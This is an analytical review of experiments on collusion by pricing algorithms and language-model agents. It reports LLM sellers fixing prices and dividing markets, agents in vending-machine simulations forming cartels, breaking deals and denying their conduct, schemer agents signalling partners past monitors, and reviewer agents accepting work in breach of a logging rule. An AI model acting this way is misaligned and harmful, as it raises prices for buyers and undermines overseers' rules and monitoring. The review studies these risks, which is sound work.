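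Long training also makes collusion less valuable to the sellers than the profit gain index suggests. The index measures profit after the sellers' strategies have settled and ignores what they lost during training. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 100 periods makes up only 0.6 per cent of the total value of a constant profit stream, so collusion that arrives after 850,000 periods is worth almost nothing by the sellers' own objective. Real firms that set prices hourly would put far more weight on later profits, with a discount factor extremely close to 1, but Q-learning starts to work badly in that range. Calvano and colleagues saw the profit gain fall again as the discount factor approached 1.

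The simulated markets also make it unusually easy for a seller to interpret a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival cannot see. With such changes, a price cut could be either cheating or a response to cheaper supplies, and a seller that retaliated in both cases would start needless price wars.

Firms could avoid the cost of training their programs in the live market by training them offline, and they probably do. Each program would then compete against a rival trained separately, on different data and perhaps with a different method. The frozen sellers in the audit lost four-fifths of their coordination when paired with a seller they had not trained against, even though both had trained in the same market with the same algorithm.

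## Experiments with language-model sellers that cannot talk to each other

A large language model can set a plausible price in the first round and adjust it after seeing a few results, because its training text already covers prices, costs and competitors. A Q-learner, by contrast, needs hundreds of thousands of periods of practice.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, started the research on whether language-model sellers collude when they cannot talk to each other. They first tested whether five models could price at all by giving each a market with no rivals. Only GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused the task. Although it had no rivals to collude with, one of its refusals cited the risk that its advice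 might manipulate prices.

Two GPT-4 sellers then competed in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Each seller saw its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself the period before. It did not know the demand function or whether its rival was a program. A run lasted 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices change hourly.

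### Two prompts

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction. In both, they told the seller that its top priority was long-run profit and that it should explore different strategies. In the profit prompt, they added that the seller should not take actions that "undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller with a lower price than its competitor usually sells more.

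Each prompt had 21 runs, and prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, and the profit gain index calculated from the reported profits was about 0.55. Under the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to the monopoly maximum.

The undercutting prompt gave the sellers no new information. When the researchers asked whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, fresh sellers with the profit prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the sellers paid attention to. This is a problem for a firm that wants to stay within the law, because a compliance officer would find nothing to remove from either prompt.

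Prompt wording mattered even more in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two bidders compete repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the full value and leave no profit. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 per cent when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

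The researchers tried to make the sellers less patient by rewriting the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the sellers' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before. But the new instruction was weak, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers its profit sooner and is easily patient enough to sustain a cartel.

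### Fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues split the sellers' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent came from sellers with the profit prompt.

Since such explanations can be misleading, the researchers tested whether the plans affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the notes in both tests, so the opposite results must come from what the sentences said.

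This is good evidence that the sellers act on their plans, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains most of the high prices. Even the sellers with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.22 more than the competitive price, several times the effect of an inserted sentence. Fish and colleagues argue that the profit prompt makes sellers cautious even when they don't write that caution down. In support, the price-war sentences raised prices by only 0.020 under the profit prompt, compared with 0.058 under the undercutting prompt.

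The sellers also retaliated very little. In ordinary play, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about 0.002. The Q-learners had responded far more strongly, though to a forced price cut. A forced cut might have drawn a larger response from the language models than the small price movements of ordinary play, but a response of 0.01 would do little to deter undercutting. The sellers may have set prices to avoid a punishment that their rivals were not going to carry out.

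### Newer models and mixed markets

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to an index of 0.43. Two sellers who both charged a steady 1.79 would score about 0.89, so prices must have varied considerably between runs or between sellers. The researchers correctly stress that the problem has survived two years of progress, but GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-4, which had come close to the monopoly profit with the same prompt.

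Lee tested what happens when the sellers run on different models. His four-seller market used the cheapest model from each of four makers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning set to the minimum and a shortened version of the profit prompt. He ran each of eleven combinations of sellers twenty times, for 200 periods per run. In the table, a run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the last 50 periods. The buyers' index is 0 when buyers do as badly as under a monopoly and 1 when they do as well as under competition.

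| Sellers | Profit gain index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
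| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

In the all-Claude markets, the sellers converged on a single price within 10 to 15 periods. Most of the all-Gemini markets were also profitable for the sellers, but in four of the twenty, prices stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had opened. That is so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers nevertheless wrote in their notes that they were in a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. The GPT sellers kept their prices near their rivals' without calculating profit, so the market price followed whichever seller had moved last.

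Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. It does not seem to be a property of the maker, given that GPT-5.2 sustained high profits in a two-seller market while GPT-5 nano did not in a four-seller one. His data also fit poorly with price-war fears as a general explanation. The phrase "price war" appeared in 53 per cent of the DeepSeek sellers' notes and 4 per cent of the Claude sellers', yet all-Claude markets were far more collusive. (DeepSeek sellers may have written about price wars because they were in one.)

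Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pairs that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than the average of the two models' uniform markets, but none of the six pairings differed clearly from that average once Lee corrected for the number of tests. There is stronger evidence that mixing lowered prices in the market with one seller of each model, where half of the runs ended near the competitive price. Unlike frozen Q-learners, language models can adapt to an unfamiliar rival within a few rounds, so using models from different vendors does not reliably prevent collusion.

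When a mixed market settled on a high price, the model that kept it high earned less than its partner. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. An investigator looking for the firm that led prices up would therefore find one that gained relatively little.

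The price gap lasted because the higher-priced sellers tolerated it. Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time after a rival newly undercut them in the first 30 periods, but only about a fifth of the time later. High prices that last without much retaliation look more like the failure to compete that critics suspected in Q-learners than like a cartel. Weak retaliation also gives firms a reason to use a more aggressive seller. When Fish and colleagues paired the profit prompt with the undercutting prompt, the undercutting seller earned more and its rival charged less than it would have against a copy of itself. Both prices still ended above the competitive level.

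### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each keeping to its own product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two sellers choose how much of each of two products to make. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. One seller could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other seller's costs were the reverse.

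In the one-shot equilibrium, each seller makes 46.7 units of its lower-cost product and 26.7 of the other. Both prices are 63.3 and each seller earns 1,444. If each instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each seller earns 1,800. A seller that re-entered its rival's market could earn an extra 200 in one round. If doing so permanently ended the arrangement, staying out would be more profitable at any discount factor above 0.36, so this cartel is easier to sustain than the single-product one.

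Lin and colleagues tested six models, each against a copy of itself, for 50 rounds. In a GPT-4.1 run that they present as representative, each seller abandoned one product, and buyers' surplus fell to 73 per cent of the competitive level. GPT-4.1 sellers divided the market even when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the models did the same, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

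Sellers can divide markets between them without harming buyers, because a seller alone in a market may still produce too much to raise the price. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the first version of the experiment, sellers often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each seller favors a different product, the price of both is 57.5, which is lower than under competition.

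Lin and colleagues believe the sellers stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation. Some of the notes support this, including one in which a GPT-4.1 seller planned to watch for sudden retaliation. But the prompt suggested that making very little of a product, or none, might be justified when costs are high. Against a rival that makes 80 units, returning to the market adds at most 50 to a seller's profit, so a seller could stay out simply because it had little to gain.

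### Telling sellers not to collude, and fining them

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran repeated simulations in which sellers with no explicit channel for coordination drifted into tacit collusion and kept prices high. The simplest remedy is to forbid collusion in the prompt, but such warnings were often not enough to stop harmful strategies that were profitable and went unpenalised. Asking the model whether it will collude is not a reliable check either, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

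Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used Lin's two-product market to compare a written ban on collusion with automated enforcement. They used three newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes. In the first, the sellers had only the market's rules. In the second, their prompt also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored quantities and applied a public schedule of penalties. The program did not override the sellers' decisions, but every round the sellers were shown whether they were under review or penalised and how to recover.

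The program looked for sellers that moved together or concentrated on one product. It began with a warning, then fined the seller 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and as a last resort removed it from the market for a few rounds. To deter collusion, the chance of a penalty times its size should be at least the gain from colluding. Dividing the market adds 356 to a seller's profit per round, and a 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the program would have to impose the lowest fine in about 56 per cent of rounds. It would have to impose a 100 per cent fine in only 20 per cent of rounds.

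The researchers graded each market from 0 to 4 by how far the sellers had specialised and how concentrated each product's market was. With no rules, the average grade was 3.10 and 50 per cent of markets received the highest grade. With the written ban, the average was 3.02 and the share was 44 per cent. With penalties, they were 1.82 and 6 per cent. The penalties lowered the average grade for all six pairs of models. The ban had mixed effects. It lowered the grade for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the grade for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

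The enforcement result is less impressive than it appears from these numbers, because the program penalised specialisation and concentration and the researchers then used the same two measures to judge whether it had worked. Sellers that spread their output more evenly across products would avoid fines and earn a better grade, whatever happened to prices. Two sellers who each made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other would get the worst grade even though buyers paid less than under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might learn to game fixed thresholds.

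The reported profits do not show whether buyers benefited from the penalties. Total profit per market fell from 79,829 with no rules to 66,815 with penalties, but the fines account for part of that drop. The reported "profit excess" matches a comparison of profit over an entire run with competitive profit in a single round, which is 2,889 for the two sellers together. The unregulated sellers earned about 27.6 times that amount over the run. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin's did, they earned far less than competing sellers would have. The experiment does show that fines can change a visible pattern of behaviour where a written ban does not.

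The threat of penalties did not work by itself either. The program took action in 81 of the 90 markets and issued 427 fines, so a real regulator would have to keep watching and fining.

### Noise, new sellers and familiar games

A fair criticism of these experiments is that the markets are too simple. Fish and colleagues added random shifts in demand, and prices stayed high under both prompts. But the shifts changed sales by only about 5 per cent at the monopoly price, and they could not hide undercutting, because each seller still saw exactly what its rival charged. Prices also stayed high when one seller had a better product.

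None of these experiments let a new seller enter the market, although entry and exit weakened coordination among Q-learners. A new language-model seller might undercut everyone, or it might read the price history and settle just below the going price, as DeepSeek did with Gemini. In the second case, buyers would pay nearly as much as before.

The models might also be recognising a textbook problem and repeating the answer from memory. Lin and colleagues chose a two-product market partly because it is rare in published texts. Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, so a seller that remembered a monopoly price of 1.93 would have been wrong in two-thirds of the runs. The mistakes are also evidence against simple recall, since freezing at 3.00 in Lee's market is not a textbook answer.

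It is harder to rule out that the models drew on general knowledge of cartels, but the results would still be relevant because a commercial pricing agent would have the same knowledge. Fish and colleagues suggest that published antitrust cases and research papers, including their own, could strengthen the tendency to collude in later models. If models recognized the experiment, that would undermine the findings only if they priced differently for real customers. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the same market twice, described once as an exercise and once as a live shop.

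## Experiments with language-model agents that can talk to each other

Sellers that cannot exchange messages must predict their rivals' behavior from past prices. With a message channel, one seller can propose a price before anyone has sold anything, and the others can accept it. But the proposal is not binding. A seller that promises to charge 55 and then charges 50 earns the same as if it had undercut its rivals without promising anything. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. It is therefore not obvious that a channel makes collusion worse, and researchers have tested this mostly by giving agents a channel without telling them what to use it for.

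### Sellers with and without a channel

The most direct comparison is in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, the lowest prices they will accept. Five sellers running on GPT-4.1 could each sell one lot of metal per round, which cost the seller $80. Five buyers, also language models, valued each lot at $100. Each round, the auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the average of the two prices if the bid at least matched the ask.

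The researchers ran ten sessions of 30 rounds in which sellers could message each other and ten in which they could not. They later added an overseer that read the messages, a demanding message from the company's chief executive, or both. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing profit by the average margin. At most 150 lots could be sold in a session.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
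|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Channel | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Channel and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Channel and executive's message | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Channel, overseer and executive's message | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could talk to each other asked for more, and their asks moved closer together over the session. This happened even though the prompt told them which round was the last, and in theory knowing that should make any agreement collapse. But they seem to have sold far fewer lots and earned less. The buyers in this experiment could hold out for a better price, unlike buyers represented by a demand formula. The margins of error overlap for both trade prices and profit, so the evidence that communication changed the sellers' asks is stronger than the evidence that it changed what buyers paid.

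Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between cost and value, but this benchmark is weak. With five buyers and five sellers who each trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 clears the market, so a seller asking $95 might be bargaining hard without colluding. The opening queue also contained random asks between $95 and $100, which gave sellers in both conditions a high starting point. Comparing prices between the two conditions is therefore more informative than comparing them with $90.

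A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, also scored the sellers' private plans for signs of coordination, without seeing their messages, and gave higher scores when the sellers could message each other. It scored the same 500 rounds ten times, and the scores agreed almost perfectly. Its scoring is therefore consistent, but the researchers did not check its accuracy against human scores.

The executive's message had the largest effect on prices. The executive warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission any seller with poor margins. A seller judged on its average price has good reason to turn down low bids whatever its rivals do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have been more reluctant to lower their prices. Some sellers did also coordinate, and one praised "seller unity" after ten rounds without any sales.

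The overseer brought the average price down to about what it was when sellers had no channel for messaging each other. Sellers knew they could lose their trading licence for colluding, and once the overseer gave their messages its highest collusion score, the experimenters cut every later message to five characters. Some sellers still sent "wait" or a single arrow. The experiment used the warning and the cut together, so their effects cannot be separated. When the experimenters added the executive's message, the overseer no longer lowered prices.

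Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers accepted lower prices than GPT-4.1 sellers ($88.63 compared with $91.44), and a mixed group fell in between, though the margins of error again overlap. With the same channel, the GPT-4.1 sellers earned $603 in this comparison and $451 in the first. Some of the buyers were now Claude models, so the choice of buyer may affect profit about as much as the channel does.

### An auction with an optional chat

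*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* covers thirteen models, compared with only two in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Its auctions had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds, and agents could message anyone or stay silent. They were instructed to maximise cumulative profit, and the prompt described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled by another system. That wording makes it easy for an agent to assume that it is not responsible for legal compliance.

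OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and scored each game out of 10 for illegal conduct. The table shows how often each model's games scored 7 or more.

| Maker | Games scoring 7 or more, by model |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 57% (Qwen-3 235B) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4), 32% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| DeepSeek | 71% (R1), 26% (V3) |
| Google | 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Mistral | 47% (Medium 3) |
| OpenAI | 62% (o4-mini), 51% (o3), 23% (GPT-4o) |
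| xAI | 75% (Grok 4), 30% (Grok 3 Mini), 19% (Grok 3) |

Many of the quoted messages are easy to interpret. Sellers proposed minimum prices, asked one another to confirm them and warned against undercutting. The percentages are less trustworthy, partly because the model that decided what counted as illegal was also one of the models being tested. The Claude models and Grok 3 ran without extended reasoning, so the table does not compare all the models under the same conditions. The scores also rate only what agents wrote, and without a version of the auction that had no chat, they can't show that buyers paid more.

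Some of the conduct that o3 marked as collusion was between a seller and a buyer rather than among sellers. Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. The extreme bid and ask presumably moved both of them ahead of their rivals, while the midpoint rule spared them from trading at those extremes. Unlike an ordinary sale, the deal would come at the other traders' expense. The experimenters had switched off messages between sellers in these games, but sellers and buyers could still make deals with each other.

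The study's results describe agents whose prompts set a profit target and did not ban coordinating prices. The study lists testing such a ban as future work.

### Cartels between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machine businesses at the same location, buy their own stock and can email their competitors. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and organised a price cartel. According to Claude World, the cartel's prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

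Accounts differ on how many rivals joined the cartel. Claude World counts all three, while TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions one. In a message quoted by Inc., Opus 4.6 told one competitor that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2, which suggests that it had at least one partner and was trying to recruit another. According to Dir.bg's *Урок по икономика*, Opus 4.6 also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. The article describes the agents' goal as maximum profit without restrictions, so the cartel was not entirely spontaneous, although the model came up with the idea of forming one.

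Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and that it performed worse at the business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days later, reports that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' conduct.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. They emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account as relayed by Reece (2026). The lower price reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and would have drawn any customer who compared prices.

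According to Andon Labs' count, as reported by TechFeed, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors kept undercutting it. Opus 5 also set up as a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This arrangement is easier to enforce than a promise because a rival that cheats can lose its discounted stock. The number of agreements is a poor guide to the harm, since customers lose much less from a cartel that collapses at once than from one that lasts.

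All of these results are harder to interpret because the agents were aware of the simulation. In an Andon Labs talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker said this awareness had become part of the models' business decisions. An agent that thinks nobody can get hurt might form a cartel as a move in a game, so its behaviour may not show whether it would do the same to real customers.

Price cooperation has also occurred outside vending-machine experiments and outside Andon Labs. Knudsen (2026) reported in August, in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, that an Anthropic experiment on how well agents work together led to price cooperation and sabotage.

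### What messages add

Sellers that can't message each other can also settle on high prices, as Lee's Claude sellers did, but only by posting prices and watching the response. In the double auction, a seller that could send messages could urge the others in the first round to hold their asks and avoid undercutting. The silent sellers' plans also contained signs of cooperation, but after the first ten rounds these sellers no longer asked for more than $90. Both groups were apparently inclined to cooperate, and the messages helped sellers act on that inclination.

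Agents can also use messages to divide up roles. In the optional-chat auction, a GPT-4o seller proposed asking 70 while another seller asked 71, so that the first would win the trade, and then swapping prices in the next round. Sellers can divide a market without messages when the division is obvious, as Lin and colleagues found when each seller kept to the product it could make more cheaply. A rotation is less obvious because the sellers all have to know who goes first.

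After one seller has cheated, the others can respond by sending messages as well as by changing their prices. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller complained that a competitor's aggressive pricing was hurting all the sellers and suggested a new minimum price. Without a channel, it could only have responded through its own price, and a price cut intended as punishment looks like more undercutting. The evidence that messages repair cartels is anecdotal. Nobody in these experiments forced a seller to cheat and then compared the recovery with and without a channel. Calvano and colleagues did force sellers to cheat and measured the recovery, but their sellers were Q-learners with no channel. Messages can also help the cheater, as when Opus 5 let Kimi K3 go on believing that their agreement still held.

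### Agents offered an unfair advantage

The sellers in these markets had a channel from the start, whereas the agents in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* chose whether to accept one. Groups of four agents played either the apple-collecting game Cleanup or a card game called Liar's Bar. In Liar's Bar, a player places one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination.

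The experimenters offered an agent one of two tools, either a private channel to one partner or a secret hint that gave both partners the same strategic advice. In Liar's Bar, the advice was not to challenge each other. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and agents faced no penalty for refusing.

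Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, but far fewer alliances formed than those rates suggest. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted every hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3 per cent of the offers led to an alliance.

The experimenters also reworded the offer. This table gives the percentage of channel offers that seven of the models accepted:

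| Model | Standard offer | Neutral wording | No mention of the game's designer | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 96 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |

The neutral offer was for the same private, exclusive channel but did not call it unfair. Both models that had refused the standard offer accepted this one. They accepted harmless tools offered in the same neutral wording at most 37 per cent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one, and some later denied having accepted.

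Agents may also have taken the offer as permission. In the standard version, the tool came from the game's designer, so an agent could reasonably treat it as part of the rules, especially in a game about lying. Leaving out the designer halved GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel and stopped Qwen2.5-7B from accepting it at all, but made little or no difference to most of the others. Removing the instruction to maximise points also affected some models. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hint 14 per cent of the time instead of always, but it still accepted every channel, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before. When the offer itself raised ethical concerns, none of the larger models accepted more than 16 per cent of the time, but an attacker would leave those concerns out.

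To see what agents did with the tools, the experimenters tested only four small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Once the channel opened in Liar's Bar, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. They revealed their own cards in about 80 per cent of their messages and agreed not to challenge each other in about 74 per cent.

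The pacts probably explain only part of the drop in the colluders' challenge rate. Each player can challenge only the one before it, so while all four players remain, at most half of the colluders' chances to challenge involve each other. Never challenging a partner would therefore bring the rate down only to about 49 per cent. The rest of the drop could come from late rounds in which mainly the colluders survived, or from challenging everyone less often. Challenging almost every claim is also poor play when players bluff less than half the time, so some of the higher score may come simply from making fewer challenges.

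The hint also reduced challenges, which is unsurprising because it was advice to the partners to hold back. In both games, scores became more unequal with the channel than with the hint. In Liar's Bar, this may be because partners could use the channel to tell each other which cards they held, while the hint contained only general advice.

### Finding a partner in an open discussion

Agents that want to collude in a private channel first need to know whom to invite. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents find partners when everyone can read their messages. In the experiments, three, five or seven agents shared a simulated workplace chat about an ordinary engineering project. Two of them were schemers that had to identify each other within 15 rounds, without knowing how many other schemers there were. The ordinary agents were told to do their work and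 report anything suspicious.

Each schemer could privately name one suspected partner, and the pair succeeded only if they named each other. If both picked at random from the other agents, they would succeed with probability 1/(N − 1)², where N is the number of agents. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of model and group size, with and without general advice on how to signal discreetly.

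| Model | Advice | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 6% | 3% |

No ordinary agent reported a schemer in any trial. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary agents, automated monitors caught between 17 and 45 per cent of the Gemini pairs that had succeeded without advice.

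Kaushik and colleagues assigned the schemers their role and told them to find a partner, so the success rates measure ability and provide little evidence of how often agents would seek a partner unprompted. Even a success rate of zero is weak evidence of inability. With advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate in the three-agent trials rose from zero to 90 per cent, and its private notes from the trials without advice show that it often held back because it might be detected.

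## Experiments in which agents check each other's work

Software teams increasingly let one AI agent review code that another has written. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub since the start of 2024. AI reviewers had examined 248,641 of them, and in most cases the reviewer was the same product as the author. These counts do not show whether the reviewers checked the code properly, or whether a person also read it.

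In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game that puts pairs of agents under pressure to approve each other's work without checking it.

### A rule the agents cannot satisfy

Two agents play ten episodes. In each, they work on separate tasks, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug or answering a question from a database. They then exchange messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete raw log, which records every tool call the partner made.

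Each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send about 1,000 characters per episode. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an account of the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An agent can never send a complete log, and the rule allows only rejection.

The score doesn't depend on whether the agents follow the rule. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. After each episode, the agents learn their score and which verdicts were right, and each writes a private note. They remember all of this in later episodes.

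*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later study that uses the same game, reports the main result. Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of runs. Rzeczpospolita adds that 66 per cent of all episodes ended this way, and that this became the norm in 79 per cent of runs.

The pairs reached this outcome in different ways. In 90 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents openly agreed to accept because the full logs would not fit. In 62.5 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent accepted alone and collected the points, and its partner then followed. In 68 per cent of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the agents reached the same conclusion separately, without discussing it in the chat.

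Rzeczpospolita reports that deleting the agents' memory eliminated the behaviour, and Luo and colleagues report that restricting memory reduced it. They object to this as a remedy because agents need memory for long jobs.

### Why following the rule scores badly

If the partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent that accepts it without seeing the log expects 10p points from its verdict, and an agent that rejects it expects 10(1 − p). In the runs that Luo and colleagues analysed, p was about 0.87, so accepting was worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Two agents that obey the rule and reject can therefore expect 2.6 points per episode between them, while two that ignore it and accept can expect 17.4. After most episodes, an agent that obeys the rule receives accurate feedback that its verdict was wrong.

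The pull grows as agents improve. At p = 0.95, accepting is worth 9.5 points and rejecting 0.5. Luo and colleagues scored the ten models on ten of the original study's fifty task sequences, and the results fit this prediction loosely:

| Model | Tasks solved | Episodes in which both accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 83% |
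| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 56% |

The five models that solved the most tasks all had rates of at least 68 per cent. The other five ranged from 14 to 85 per cent, so something besides competence strongly affects the rate.

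Of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. This does not prove that the notes cause the change, since an agent may be writing down a decision it would have made anyway.

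When the researchers rewarded agents for accepting work regardless of its quality, the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. An agent trying only to maximise its score would have accepted every time. The newspaper attributes the drop to the model breaking the rule only when it could justify doing so as judging the work correctly. This is a second-hand account of one model, but it suggests that the points matter partly as information about which verdicts are accurate.

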